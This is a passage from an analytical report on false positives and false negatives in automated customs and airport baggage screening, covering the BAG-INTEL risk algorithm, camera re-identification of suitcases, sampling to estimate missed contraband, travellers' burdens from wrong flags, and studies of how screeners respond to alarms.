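ln[H(1 − F) / (F(1 − H))],

which measures how far the odds differ between a flag and no flag. With the error rates above, the weights would be 0.21 for intelligence, 0.37 for the dog and 0.42 for the scan. The officers in the example undervalued intelligence, perhaps because it identifies few of the bags with contraband. But it rarely flags harmless bags either, so a flag from it means a good deal.

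Expert weights are a reasonable starting point for a customs service that has never measured the error rates of its intelligence or its dogs. As officers record inspection results, the service can replace expert opinions with measured rates. Eid tested the algorithm on simulated indicators. These tests can show how the calculation behaves, but not how often it would be wrong at an airport.

Once each bag has a probability of containing contraband, officers can weigh the risk of missing contraband against that of opening a clean bag. If a miss is k times as bad as opening a clean bag, it makes sense to open a bag when its probability exceeds 1/(1 + k). With k at 50, the threshold is about 2%, and officers would open every bag with at least two flags. They would find about 80 of the 100 bags with contraband and open 458 clean ones. Selecting bags by the scan alone, as in the first section,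 would find 90 but mean opening 4,995 clean ones. With k at 500, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and officers would also open the bags flagged only by the scan. They would then find about 13 more bags with contraband and open 4,651 more clean ones.

These figures assume that the three indicators err independently, but they may not. A dog handler who knows about a tip-off might read more into the dog's behaviour, and the tip-off would then count twice. The officer's opinion of the X-ray image overlaps even more with the software's result because both come from the same scan. Treating them as separate evidence could make a harmless bag look much riskier than it is.

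### Finding the right suitcase again

A flag is useful only if officers can find the bag. Some airports attach a radio tag to a suspicious suitcase after the scan, and the tag sets off an alarm when the owner carries the suitcase into the customs area. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *MVB*, point out that tags cost money, require labour and can fall off, in which case a correctly flagged bag leaves unnoticed. Martel explains that staff also have to remove the tag after the inspection, or the owner may be stopped again on the next trip.

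Cameras avoid these problems but can confuse one suitcase with another. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the scanner manufacturer Nuctech, photographed bags at an airport with three cameras above the conveyor and four at each customs gate. Their software compares an image from the gate with the conveyor images and ranks the bags by similarity. The task is difficult because many suitcases look alike, and a suitcase's appearance can change with the lighting, the viewing angle and how much of it is hidden behind its owner.

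The researchers published images of 4,519 bags and set aside 500 bags for testing. Their best program ranked the correct bag first for 50% of the gate images. Seven years later, in *BagDINO*, Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2026) adapted a large, general-purpose image model and reached 87% on the same collection, with the correct bag among the first five for 96% of the images. The best earlier first-place result they cite is higher, at 89%. None of these programs is BAG-INTEL's own, but they show how accurate the technology can be.

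An error at this stage can let a flagged suitcase leave or lead officers to stop the wrong one. Suppose that 500 suitcases arrive, the system has flagged ten of them, and a camera program at the gate matches 87% of suitcases correctly. On average, it will match 8.7 of the flagged suitcases correctly and 1.3 incorrectly. It will also match about 64 of the 490 others with the wrong suitcase. If each of those 64 is equally likely to be matched with any of the other 499 suitcases, about 1.3 will be matched with a flagged one. Customs officers would then stop roughly one wrong suitcase for every seven right ones.

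Barletta and colleagues found that the real errors often involved near-duplicates with the same shape, material and colours, so the owner of a common model is more likely to be stopped in someone else's place. Accepting only matches with high similarity scores would not solve this, because some of the wrong matches had high scores too. The researchers suggest storing more views of each bag, perhaps six or more, instead of the one to three used in the test. Combining all the images from a gate might also work better than judging each image separately, as the test did.

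The published tests are easier than a customs exit in one respect, because every bag in them has a match. Zhang and colleagues left out bags that they could not identify at both places, such as cabin bags. At an airport, the system also has to recognise that a cabin bag was never on the conveyor, so it needs a minimum similarity for a match. If this threshold is too low, the system matches cabin bags with flagged suitcases, and if it is too high, flagged suitcases get through.

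Officers could correct some of these errors by comparing the photographs, or checking the number on the paper label, before opening a suitcase. A suitcase that has passed through the gate unrecognised is harder to recover. If the scan flags 90% of bags with contraband and the cameras recognise 87% of those, officers will stop only about 78% of the bags with contraband. By February 2025, BAG-INTEL's engineers had developed a first set of algorithms for assessing what CORDIS calls "reidentification risk".

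### Targets and published results

According to CORDIS's *AI-based tools to streamline airport customs control*, BAG-INTEL aimed to detect at least 20% more contraband, improve passenger flow by at least 20% and reduce the use of customs staff by at least 20%. In later descriptions, the staffing target is only to avoid increasing the number of staff.

To find 20% more with 20% fewer staff, each officer would have to find 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, times as much. If officers spend their time opening bags and each bag takes as long as before, the PPV has to rise by half, for example from 2% to 3%. That seems achievable if the old selection was poor. Martel's summary of the objective, to open only bags that contain contraband, is much more ambitious. A realistic system could come close to that only by missing much of the contraband.

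A 20% increase in finds is also weak evidence about the hit rate. If officers used to find 10 of every 100 bags with contraband, the target would be 12, and they would still miss 88. Finds might rise because smugglers were bringing in more. A fair test would compare the new and old methods on the same flights, or assign flights to one or the other at random.

The project's published outputs give no hit rate or false alarm rate from an airport, and no result for any of the 20% targets. In May 2026, CORDIS's *Intelligent system for improved efficiency and effectiveness* listed three conference papers and four other documents. The papers cover Eid's algorithm, the computer architecture and a way of linking data from different sources. The other documents are communication and marketing plans, a progress report on communication and a list of requirements. Martel (2026) expected the final evaluation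 in August 2026, so figures may still follow.

By the last detailed progress report, in February 2025, the partners had installed cameras at Billund and were training the recognition software on scans of real drugs supplied by a customs service. They had yet to run tests with realistic data and the complete system. Training images are in short supply across the field. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) describes an assessment of weapons detection that found this shortage was slowing progress and called for clearer standards for testing performance.

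A successor project, CustomAI, began in November 2025 under the same coordinator and deals with cargo and parcels instead of suitcases. CORDIS's *New AI tool to improve customs operations* gives the project's main aim as reducing false positives. Its trials include tests on shipping containers, on parcels at Copenhagen Airport and, in a laboratory, on illegally exported cultural goods, according to BAG-INTEL's *Building an Integrated Security Ecosystem* (2026) and the Spanish tax agency, Agencia Tributaria.

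BAG-INTEL was meant to scan every bag, but CustomAI filters cargo in stages. Software first assesses the paperwork and other data. Only the items it selects go to a vapour detector, and those the detector flags go to an X-ray scanner with recognition software. People then inspect the items the scanner flags. Suppose that each stage passes on 90% of the items with contraband and 10% of the harmless ones, and that the stages err independently. If 100 of 100,000 items contained contraband, about 73 of those and 100 harmless items would reach the inspectors. The PPV would be about 42%, compared with 0.9% after the first stage alone.

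The tradeoff is 27 misses instead of ten. The ten items missed at the first stage would leave no vapour reading or X-ray image to check later.

### Misses that nobody sees

BAG-INTEL's developers wanted the system to improve with use. Officers would record what they found in each bag they opened, and a machine learning program would use these records to refine the risk assessment. The records show which flags were right and which were false positives, but they contain no false negatives if officers open only flagged bags.

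A system that learns only from such records can become worse without anyone noticing. Suppose travellers bring in two kinds of contraband, A and B, in 50 bags each. The system flags 45 of the bags with A but only ten of those with B. The officers then record 55 finds, 82% of them A, although the two kinds are equally common. A program trained on these records would underestimate how common B is and might give less weight to signs of it. It would then flag fewer bags with B, and B would look even rarer in the next set of records. The PPV might still rise, because a larger share of the flags would be for the kind the system already recognised well.

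If a camera error leads officers to stop the wrong suitcase and they find nothing, they may record the flagged bag as harmless. If the flagged bag did contain contraband, the program learns from its X-ray image that such bags are safe.

Officers who look at the X-ray images will catch some of the software's misses. These are useful for training, but they can't show how many misses remain, because the officers open only bags in which they notice something. A proper estimate requires opening unflagged bags at random. A computer should choose them, since an officer asked to pick at random may still favour bags that look suspicious. The owners of these bags lose time and privacy, and customs needs legal authority to open them.

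The difficulty is the number of bags officers would have to open. If a share q of the unflagged bags contains contraband, the chance of finding at least one such bag in a random sample of n unflagged bags is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/q. One miss proves only that misses occur. To estimate q to within about half its value in either direction, with 95% confidence, officers would have to find around 15 misses.

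| Contraband in unflagged bags | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample to estimate the rate to within half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 15,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 154,000 |

In the customs hall described in the first section, the system missed ten bags among the 94,915 it did not flag, or about one in 9,500. If officers opened a random 1% of the unflagged bags, or 949, they would find 0.1 missed bags on average. They would probably have to sample ten times as much traffic at the same rate to find one.

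Finding no contraband in a small sample of unflagged bags proves very little. If officers open 1,000 unflagged bags and find nothing, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of all unflagged bags contain contraband. The system could still have missed up to 285 bags with contraband, compared with 90 finds, so its hit rate could be anything from 24% to 100%. If officers opened 10,000 bags and found nothing, the lower limit would be about 76%.

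Customs services can also plant test bags, as airports do with threat images, and a few hundred would give a fairly precise hit rate. But that rate applies only to the kinds of contraband staff chose to plant and the ways they packed it, whereas a random sample of bags can also turn up something nobody expected.

A more efficient sample concentrates on the bags that came closest to being opened. In the example with three indicators, if officers open every bag with at least two flags, about 20 bags with contraband go unopened, and 19 of them are among the roughly 11,100 bags with exactly one flag. A random sample of 2,000 bags from that group would contain 3.4 bags with contraband on average, compared with 0.4 in a sample of the same size from all unopened bags.

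The bags without flags still need to be sampled, because the low risk assigned to them may be wrong. If officers opened 2,000 bags from each group, each find among the bags with one flag would represent about 5.5 bags, and each find among those with none about 44. Adding the finds together without these weights would underestimate the misses. The weighted estimate would still depend heavily on luck, since a single find among the bags without flags would raise it by about 44.

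## What a wrong flag costs the traveller

A miss may never be discovered, but the owner of a harmless bag often notices a false positive. Staff hold the bag back or search it, and the owner has to wait or finds out about the search later. Hardly anyone counts these delays and searches, so most of the evidence about them comes from complaints, official letters and a few studies.

### Suitcases opened in the basement at Schiphol

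Since 2003, Dutch customs officers have checked every flight from Aruba, Bonaire, Curaçao, Sint Maarten, Suriname and Venezuela for drugs. According to Dutch Customs' *100% checks*, travellers who arrive at Amsterdam Schiphol on these flights can expect sniffer dogs, an interview, an inspection of their clothing, and X-ray and physical inspections of their luggage. Thornhill (2026), in *Douane mag koffer van reiziger uit Suriname openen*, writes that officers examine checked suitcases in the baggage basement and may open one if something on the scan stands out. They don't need the owner's permission and may force a lock. If they open a suitcase in the owner's absence, they leave a note.

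Until about 2017, officers scanned suitcases in the arrivals hall after the owners had picked them up. The Daily Herald's *Customs asked to better inform passengers about 100% control* reports that this often led to long queues and frustrated passengers who had just come off a night flight. Scanning suitcases in the basement spares passengers that queue, but if officers open a suitcase there, its owner can't explain an unfamiliar object or watch what they do.

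One traveller found the note at home after a holiday in Curaçao. He told the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Dutch public authorities, that customs had violated his privacy. In June 2018 the Ombudsman rejected the complaint because customs had broken no rules, but asked it to tell travellers in advance what could happen to their luggage. Customs added the information to its website and app, and promised signs at the gates and in the arrivals hall.

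None of these accounts gives the share of suitcases that officers open, or the share of opened suitcases that contain drugs. Without these figures, nobody outside the customs service can calculate a false alarm rate or a PPV.

It is also unclear how much of the selection is automated. Customs checks all luggage from these flights as a matter of policy, so no algorithm has to choose which suitcases to scan. Neither Thornhill nor The Daily Herald says whether software or an officer first spots a suspicious object in the image. In a letter about how it selects travellers, Douane, the Dutch customs service, lists risky countries of departure, flight information, tips from other agencies, sniffer dogs and information from "the scan and detection process". According to Schiphol's *How do we check your suitcase?*, a detection algorithm examines hand baggage at the airport alongside staff, but that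 is part of the security check before departure.

Owners who find a broken lock or missing belongings can claim compensation. Thornhill says they have to provide evidence of the damage and of customs' possible involvement, and the note can help with this. Customs usually replies within eight weeks and doesn't guarantee payment.

A wrongly suspected traveller can be detained, which is far worse than losing a lock. In a standard letter from 2007, the Koninklijke Marechaussee, the military police force that guards the Dutch border, apologised to travellers whom customs officers had detained during a 100% check and investigators had then found innocent. The force promised to take them back to the airport, destroy any photographs and fingerprints, and keep their names off the blacklist of drug couriers. Travellers could reclaim expenses they could prove, but the letter offered no compensation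 for lost time or distress. It gave no reason for the arrests, so a baggage scan may have contributed to only some of them.

Travellers have objected to the checks for many years. A member of the Dutch parliament said in a 2007 debate that people found them humiliating (Vaste commissie voor Justitie, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg*, 2007). Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch Customs Engages Caribbean and Surinamese Travelers to Improve Controversial 100% Checks* reports that many critics consider them discriminatory. Customs officials met Caribbean and Surinamese travellers to hear their suggestions, and acknowledged that the checks "can feel intense" (Aruba News, *Dutch Customs Seeks to Improve 100% Controls for Travelers from Aruba*, 2026).

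The checks apply to everyone on these flights, whatever their nationality, but some people fly these routes much more often than others. Suppose that customs scans every suitcase on one route and 5% of those on another, and that 5% of the harmless suitcases scanned on either route trigger an alarm. A harmless suitcase then has a 5% chance of a false alarm on the first route and a 0.25% chance on the second, a twentyfold difference even though the scanner's error rate is the same on both. Customs could justify this difference if smuggling is much more common on the first route, but the false alarms would be no easier for somebody who flies to Curaçao every year to see family.

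### Second searches of hand luggage

New CT scanners at UK airports allow passengers to leave liquids, and in some cases electronics, in their bags. London City Airport is among those that have reported faster queues. In August 2026 the consumer organisation Which? published Pasola's *5 surprising airport security mistakes slowing you down at new scanners*, which advises passengers whose bags are still searched by hand after the scan. It describes how the same harmless belongings kept attracting attention, including a protein powder and an insulated water bottle.

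Pasola now takes such items out of the bag before the scan, although staff may ask why. That avoids some searches but requires the unpacking that the new scanners were supposed to make unnecessary. This is one frequent traveller's experience, and Pasola had to guess what had triggered each search.

The explosives detection systems that CASRA simulated give a rough idea of how many bags staff would have to search in countries where every alarm leads to a manual search. If 180 passengers on a flight each carry one harmless bag, a false alarm rate of 5% leads to nine searches on average, and a rate of 20% to 36.

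An earlier generation of equipment examined liquids separately. Airports had restricted liquids in hand luggage since November 2006, after the discovery of a plot to bomb transatlantic flights, and wanted to know how much disruption further screening would cause. *False alarm rates of liquid explosives detection systems* (Dzhongova et al., 2017) reports tests of 39 liquids, aerosols and gels on five machines, with containers filled to four levels, from a quarter full to full. This gave 780 combinations, each measured many times. The tests took place in a laboratory, so they did not measure delays at a real checkpoint.

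The researchers then modelled a checkpoint where a second type of machine tests whatever the first has flagged. Partly filled containers made a negligible difference to the overall false alarm rate, but about twice as many items needed the second test. If, hypothetically, the first machine flags 5% of harmless full bottles and 10% of harmless part-full ones, and the second confirms 2% of those alarms, then part-full bottles need the second test twice as often, but their final false alarm rate is only 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for full bottles.

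| | 1,000 full bottles | 1,000 part-full bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Second tests | 50 | 100 |
| Alarms after both tests | 1 | 2 |

An airport that published only the final false alarm rate would report 0.1% or 0.2%. That figure would leave out nearly all the passengers who had to wait for a second test because they had drunk some of their water.

### When false alarms fall on the same people

TRESSPASS was an EU research project on border checks that vary with the risk assigned to each traveller. TRESSPASS's *Typology of ethical, legal and societal issues of risk based screening concepts* (2020) identifies twelve ways in which such checks can harm people. They fall into three categories:

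- **Privacy and data protection:** intrusion into private spaces, the body or private life, and disclosure of what officers find.
- **Unfair distribution:** extra burdens on people who cannot go through the standard check, who repeatedly set off false alarms or about whom officers have wrong or incomplete data, as well as effects on people who are not travelling.
- **Restrictions of liberty:** stopping travellers without specific suspicion, a lack of accountability or transparency, and misuse of data.

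In the typology, a closed suitcase is a private space whose contents may reveal, for example, an illness. Opening it in front of other passengers is a separate harm, because bystanders learn things that only the officers needed to know. A search in a basement therefore protects privacy better than one in an arrivals hall, but it is less accountable because the owner cannot see how the officers behave.

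The project planned to use the typology to compare designs for border checks on scales from hardly any impact to very intrusive. Such a comparison can show that one design is harder on travellers than another, but not how much contraband officers would have to find to justify the difference.

TRESSPASS also separates two kinds of alarm that this report counts together as false positives. A "false alarm" results from an error, as when software trained on unrepresentative data treats normal behaviour as unusual, which better training data could prevent. In a "natural alarm", the system correctly detects something unusual, but the traveller is harmless. A person whose disability makes them move differently might set off natural alarms repeatedly, and better training data would not necessarily help.

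Weydner-Volkmann (2017), in *Risk Based Passenger Screening in Aviation Security*, gives the example of wheelchair users, who would set off a walk-through metal detector every time, so checkpoints have alternative procedures for them. If the alternative is more intrusive than the standard check, they bear a greater burden on every trip.

An average false alarm rate hides such differences. Suppose a system flags 5% of harmless bags, and each traveller makes 20 trips. If every trip carries the same independent 5% risk, the probability of at least one wrong flag is

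1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

So 64% of travellers would get at least one wrong flag, and hardly any would get more than four. Suppose instead that 4% of travellers always pack something that triggers the alarm. For the average to stay at 5%, everyone else's risk must be about 1% per trip. The table compares the two cases for 1,000 travellers with harmless bags.

| Over 20 trips | Everyone has the same risk | 4% of travellers always trigger the alarm |
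|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Travellers never flagged | 358 | 779 |
| Travellers flagged at least once | 642 | 221 |
| Travellers flagged five times or more | 3 | 40 |
| Travellers flagged on every trip | 0 | 40 |

In the second case, 40 people receive 800 of the 1,000 wrong flags. Most travellers would consider the system excellent, because nearly four in five never have a problem with it. The 40 might reasonably conclude that staff were singling them out, even if nobody intended to and the software had no information about them beyond the contents of their bags.

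The airport could tell the two cases apart by checking how often a wrong flag is followed by another on the same traveller's next trip. If everyone has the same risk, this happens 5% of the time. If some travellers always trigger the alarm, it happens about 80% of the time, because those travellers get most of the wrong flags.

To measure directly which travellers are wrongly flagged, the airport would have to keep records of harmless people. According to Weydner-Volkmann, traditional passenger screening does not store data about individuals once staff have cleared them. This protects their privacy but leaves the airport without that information. A survey asking frequent flyers how often they have been searched would avoid a permanent database, though people with bad experiences might be more likely to take part. Staff could also record, without names, which kinds of harmless item cause alarms,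 and researchers could then estimate which travellers are likely to carry them.

### How many false alarms people say they accept

In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many false positives the public considers justified. Their survey covered the automated analysis of passenger name records, which police and border authorities use to look for terrorists and serious criminals. It did not cover bag searches.

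A market research company surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland in April 2023, using a sample designed to represent the population by age, gender and region. It randomly assigned 772 of them to questions about air travel and 778 to the same questions about sea travel.

Each participant read about 200 passengers, some of whom a computer had flagged. Police had then examined the flagged passengers' data and found zero to four genuine suspects and one to 30 innocent people. The researchers varied these numbers at random and showed invented passport photographs to make the passengers seem more real. Participants then chose between identifying more criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent people's privacy, even if the police received fewer alerts about criminals.

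Each answer sets a limit on the number of false alarms that a participant would accept. For a participant who saw ten false alarms, the researchers placed the preferred number between ten and 200 if the person chose security, and between zero and ten if the person chose privacy. They then estimated the average with a regression model designed for such ranges.

| Group | False alarms accepted per 200 passengers | Share |
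|---|---|---|
| Air travel, all | 25.8 (95% confidence interval 23.2–28.5) | 12.9% |
| Air travel, men | 22.9 | 11.4% |
| Air travel, women | 29.4 | 14.7% |
| Sea travel, all | 22.1 (19.6–24.6) | 11.1% |
| Sea travel, men | 19.4 | 9.7% |
| Sea travel, women | 24.9 | 12.5% |

If flags were independent, a rate of 12.9% would give an innocent traveller a 94% chance of at least one wrong flag in 20 trips. Wernick and colleagues calculate that a similar rate on flights between the EU and other countries would require about 140,000 manual checks a day.

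The number of genuine suspects in the story made no measurable difference to the answers. Participants seem to have tolerated about as many false alarms when the police found nobody as when they found four suspects. This suggests they were expressing a general preference for security over privacy more than weighing the false alarms against the number of suspects found. The researchers never showed anyone more than 30 false alarms, so for participants who still chose security at 30, any estimate of how many more they would have accepted depends entirely on the model's assumptions.

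The researchers also suggest that tolerance was high because Finns have unusually high trust in the police and because people may assume that false alarms happen to others. Only about 2% of the participants said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland, so we can learn little from the survey about the people who may have most reason to expect repeated stops. In the story, the police also recognised every innocent passenger as innocent, and nobody learned of a criminal whom the computer had missed. The researchers acknowledge that a known miss, such as a successful attack, could have changed people's answers.

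The 12.9% figure doesn't establish an acceptable false alarm rate for baggage. An official can check passenger data without the passenger noticing, whereas a bag search may involve waiting, a broken lock or strangers handling the traveller's underwear. Survey respondents also judged how many of 200 people the system could acceptably flag by mistake on one occasion, not whether it could flag the same person every time.

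### The argument that searches are brief and misses are worse

People who defend intensive checks point out that a miss can harm others far more than a search harms the owner of a bag. In GFC Nieuws' *100% controle op Schiphol is gerechtvaardigd* (2026), a reader named H. Smeltz argues that full checks on flights from Suriname are justified because drug smuggling on the route is persistent and leads to deaths. Smeltz wants officers to treat honest travellers with respect, but thinks safety matters more than convenience. He or she also wants opponents of full checks to explain how else they would stop the smuggling.

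The challenge to opponents is fair, but part of the argument supports checking people more than searching suitcases, because the deaths Smeltz describes are those of couriers who swallow drugs and die when a package bursts. The argument is much stronger for explosives. A single miss could kill everyone on board, so searches may be worthwhile even if nearly all of them find nothing.

This reasoning can justify a large number of false positives, but not any particular way of distributing them. Both cases in the table above have a total of 1,000 wrong flags, so a calculation that counts every search equally would give the same result for both.

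A single search may well be brief, but the wait for it can be much longer, because flagged bags queue for the same staff. Suppose a lane screens 150 harmless bags an hour, and one employee searches those the system flags, taking 90 seconds on average. If bags arrive at random and search times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a search begins:

wait = search time × u / (1 − u),

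where u is the share of the time that the employee is busy. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the employee has seven or eight bags an hour to search and is busy 19% of the time, so the average wait is about 21 seconds. At 20%, there are 30 bags an hour, the employee is busy 75% of the time, and the wait rises to four and a half minutes. Four times as many false alarms make the wait about thirteen times as long. If each search took two minutes instead of 90 seconds, flagged bags would arrive as fast as the employee could search them, and the queue would tend to keep growing.

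Airports could add staff or reduce the false alarm rate, but neither would stop the same harmless item from triggering the alarm on every trip. Letting known travellers through despite an alarm would help them, but it would cause a miss if one of them carried something dangerous. A quicker second test avoids that problem if it is reliable enough to show whether the alarm was false. At the speeds Butler and Poole gave for the trace test, a traveller whose bag always triggered the alarm would spend about 16 minutes on tests over 20 trips if staff wiped only the outside of the bag, and at least 40 minutes if they opened it.

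## How false alarms change what screeners do

A false alarm delays the traveller and can change how a screener treats the next alarm. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who often experience false alarms may trust the system less, react more slowly and ignore some alarms, including true ones. Swiss researchers have measured this "cry-wolf effect" in professional screeners, and have also found that an alarm in the wrong place can lead a screener to miss something elsewhere in the bag.

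### Three detection systems and 122 screeners

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on a simulator. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives (explosive material without the other parts of a bomb) in X-ray images that showed each cabin bag from two angles. One group worked without help. For the other three groups, simulated detection systems put a red frame around any possible explosive they found, but did not look for guns or knives. The screener could then clear or reject the bag.

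Two of these systems, one similar to the equipment then in use and one with few false alarms, appeared in the earlier discussion of thresholds. The third imitated a risk-based checkpoint that switches on the standard system for only a quarter of bags, so its hit and false-alarm rates are both about a quarter of the standard system's. The table also gives d′, calculated from these two rates, and accuracy, assuming that 8% of the images contained explosives.

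| System | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy | PPV | Alarms the screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 80% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 92% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 89% | 0.3 | 32% |

The aid helped most with the threats that screeners were worst at finding. Screeners were confident about complete bombs and found between 79% and 88% of them, far more than two of the three systems flagged, so the aid added little. They were less confident about bare explosives and missed more of them when working alone, and the two systems with a d′ of 1.9 helped greatly with these. The risk-based system was more accurate than the standard one but helped less, so Hügli and colleagues recommend describing a system by its d′ and PPV rather than its accuracy.

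Even so, screeners who worked with the standard system ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives. Out of 100 bags with bare explosives, the system would flag 86 and miss 14, and the screeners would clear about 43 of the 86. They would find some of the 14 on their own, but probably not enough to make up for the 43. If staff had searched every flagged bag, the hit rate for bare explosives would have been higher.

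The screeners also cleared most of the false alarms. Although the standard system flagged four times as many harmless bags as the other two, screeners in all three groups rejected a similar share of harmless bags, only slightly more than the unaided group did. CASRA considers this good news for checkpoints, which could not cope with searching 20% of all bags, but the screeners achieved it partly by dismissing correct alarms.

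### Following alarms as often as they are right

In all three groups, screeners followed alarms at a rate close to the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct. The risk-based system gave a quarter as many false alarms as the standard one, but the same share of its alarms were false, and screeners followed both systems' alarms at about the same rate. The proportion of alarms that are false seems to affect compliance more than the number of false alarms does.

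Psychologists use the term probability matching for responding to alarms about as often as they are correct. If three alarms in ten are correct, a person acts on about three in ten and ignores the others. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding task while also dealing with alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all of them or to none.

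An earlier conference abstract on the screener experiment, *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2019), suggests that screeners use the same strategy, particularly for difficult targets. But the compliance figures alone cannot establish this. If a system gives 1,000 alarms and 300 are correct, three screeners could each follow 300 alarms for very different reasons.

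| Screener | Correct alarms followed | False alarms followed | Bags with explosives cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks alarms at random | 90 of 300 | 210 of 700 | 210 |
| Recognises some explosives | 180 of 300 | 120 of 700 | 120 |
| Recognises every explosive | 300 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 0 |

All three have a compliance of 30%, equal to the PPV, although one of them never makes a mistake. The real screeners fell between the extremes. They followed correct alarms more often than false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random, but they also cleared many bags containing bare explosives.

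The PPV still seems to have influenced the screeners. Compliance rose from 28% with the standard system to 48% with the system that gave few false alarms. If screeners had treated both systems' alarms the same way, a rise that large would have required them to follow virtually every correct alarm and no false ones, but they ignored far too many correct alarms for that. Those who saw a larger share of false alarms probably wanted stronger evidence before they rejected a bag. However, each group consisted of different people and had only about 30 members, so chance could explain part of the gap.

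An average can also hide differences between individuals. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm warned of faulty products. The proportion of alarms that were correct (the PPV) was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the group. In the groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less, students on average followed alarms almost exactly as often as the alarms were correct, which looked like probability matching. Of the 35 students in those groups, however, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms and three followed practically all of them. The other 16 followed some and ignored some, and they tended to follow a larger share than were correct. When half the alarms were correct, for example, they followed 66%.

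The same could be true of screeners. An average of 28% might mean that everyone follows about a quarter of the alarms, or that a few people reject nearly every flagged bag while most clear nearly all of them. An airport would have to look at individual records to find out which.

### Whether it makes sense to ignore alarms

Probability matching is hard to justify. Suppose a screener knows nothing about a flagged bag except that 30% of alarms are correct. The table shows the average result for 100 alarms, with harm measured in needless searches. One miss is as bad as k needless searches.

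| Response | Misses | Needless searches | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 10 | Cost if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 30 | 0 | 30 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Follow 30% at random | 21 | 21 | 42 | 231 | 21,021 |
| Follow every alarm | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Matching is never the cheapest response. If a screener follows a share s of the alarms at random, the expected cost per alarm is

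s × (1 − PPV) + (1 − s) × PPV × k.

This is a straight line in s, so its lowest point is always at one end. Which end depends on whether the PPV exceeds 1/(1 + k), as with the choice of which suitcases to open. In this example, the screener should follow every alarm if k is greater than about 2.3, and ignore every alarm if k is smaller.

Students in the chemical plant simulation lost the same number of points for missing a real problem as for responding to a false alarm. When they couldn't check alarms and fewer than half were correct (a PPV below 0.5), their best strategy was to ignore all of them. Manzey and colleagues note that this holds only if misses are not much worse than false alarms. They suspect that the students who responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were correct were reluctant to ignore them completely but also wanted to get on with their other task.

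Missing a bomb in aviation security is far worse than missing undeclared cigarettes at customs. If one bag in a million held a bomb, only about one in 230,000 of the standard system's alarms would be correct. Searching 230,000 bags for 90 seconds each would take one employee about three working years and delay 230,000 travellers. Most people would probably accept that to keep a bomb off an aircraft. A customs officer looking for cigarettes could reasonably ignore alarms that a screener should follow.

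Real screeners also see the image, which can justify overruling the machine if it is strong evidence that the bag is safe. The screener in the earlier table who recognises some explosives clears 700 flagged bags, of which 120, or about one in six, contain explosives. Clearing them all would make sense only if a miss were less than five times as bad as a needless search.

Screeners experience false alarms and missed threats differently, which may be part of the problem. A false alarm immediately holds up the queue while a colleague searches the bag and finds nothing. Hardly any screener will ever see a real bomb, let alone learn that they missed one.

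### Alarms that people can check

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the chemical plant when people could check whether an alarm was true. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check a product before deciding what to do. The check took about eight seconds and was always right. Even when only one alarm in ten was true, the students checked nearly every alarm, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were right. In another experiment, the check took about 14 seconds, but only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms.

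The students were more willing to risk a false alarm than a miss, although the experiment penalised both errors equally. When 90% of alarms were correct, they often acted without checking and accepted a 10% chance of being wrong. When 90% were false, ignoring an alarm carried the same 10% risk, but they checked instead.

Checking alarms left less time for other work. With a PPV of 0.5 or less, students who could check the alarms completed about 19% fewer orders in a second task than those in the first experiment who could not. In a further experiment, students also had a third task, and the heavier workload affected how they dealt with alarms. The students who checked carefully may therefore be a poor model for screeners at a busy checkpoint.

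On-screen alarm resolution is a weak check of this kind for bare explosives. The screener has to judge the alarm from the X-ray image, and the aid exists because bare explosives are hard to recognise there. A trace test or a manual search is closer to what the students had, because it gives the screener new information about the bag.

### How a false positive can cause a false negative

A later study by Hügli (also spelled Huegli), Chavaillaz and colleagues, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (2025), examined alarms that mark the wrong place. The researchers tested screeners at one airport, 112 according to the article's main text and 115 according to its list of highlights. They excluded seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not completed the test, leaving 99 for the analysis.

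Each screener judged 534 images of cabin bags, with up to 15 seconds for each. The images included 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. As before, the system looked only for explosives. It correctly marked 48 of the bombs and gave 32 false alarms, so 60% of its alarms were correct. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups, which differed only in where the false alarms occurred.

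| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Wrong alarms on bags with guns | Wrong alarms on bags with knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

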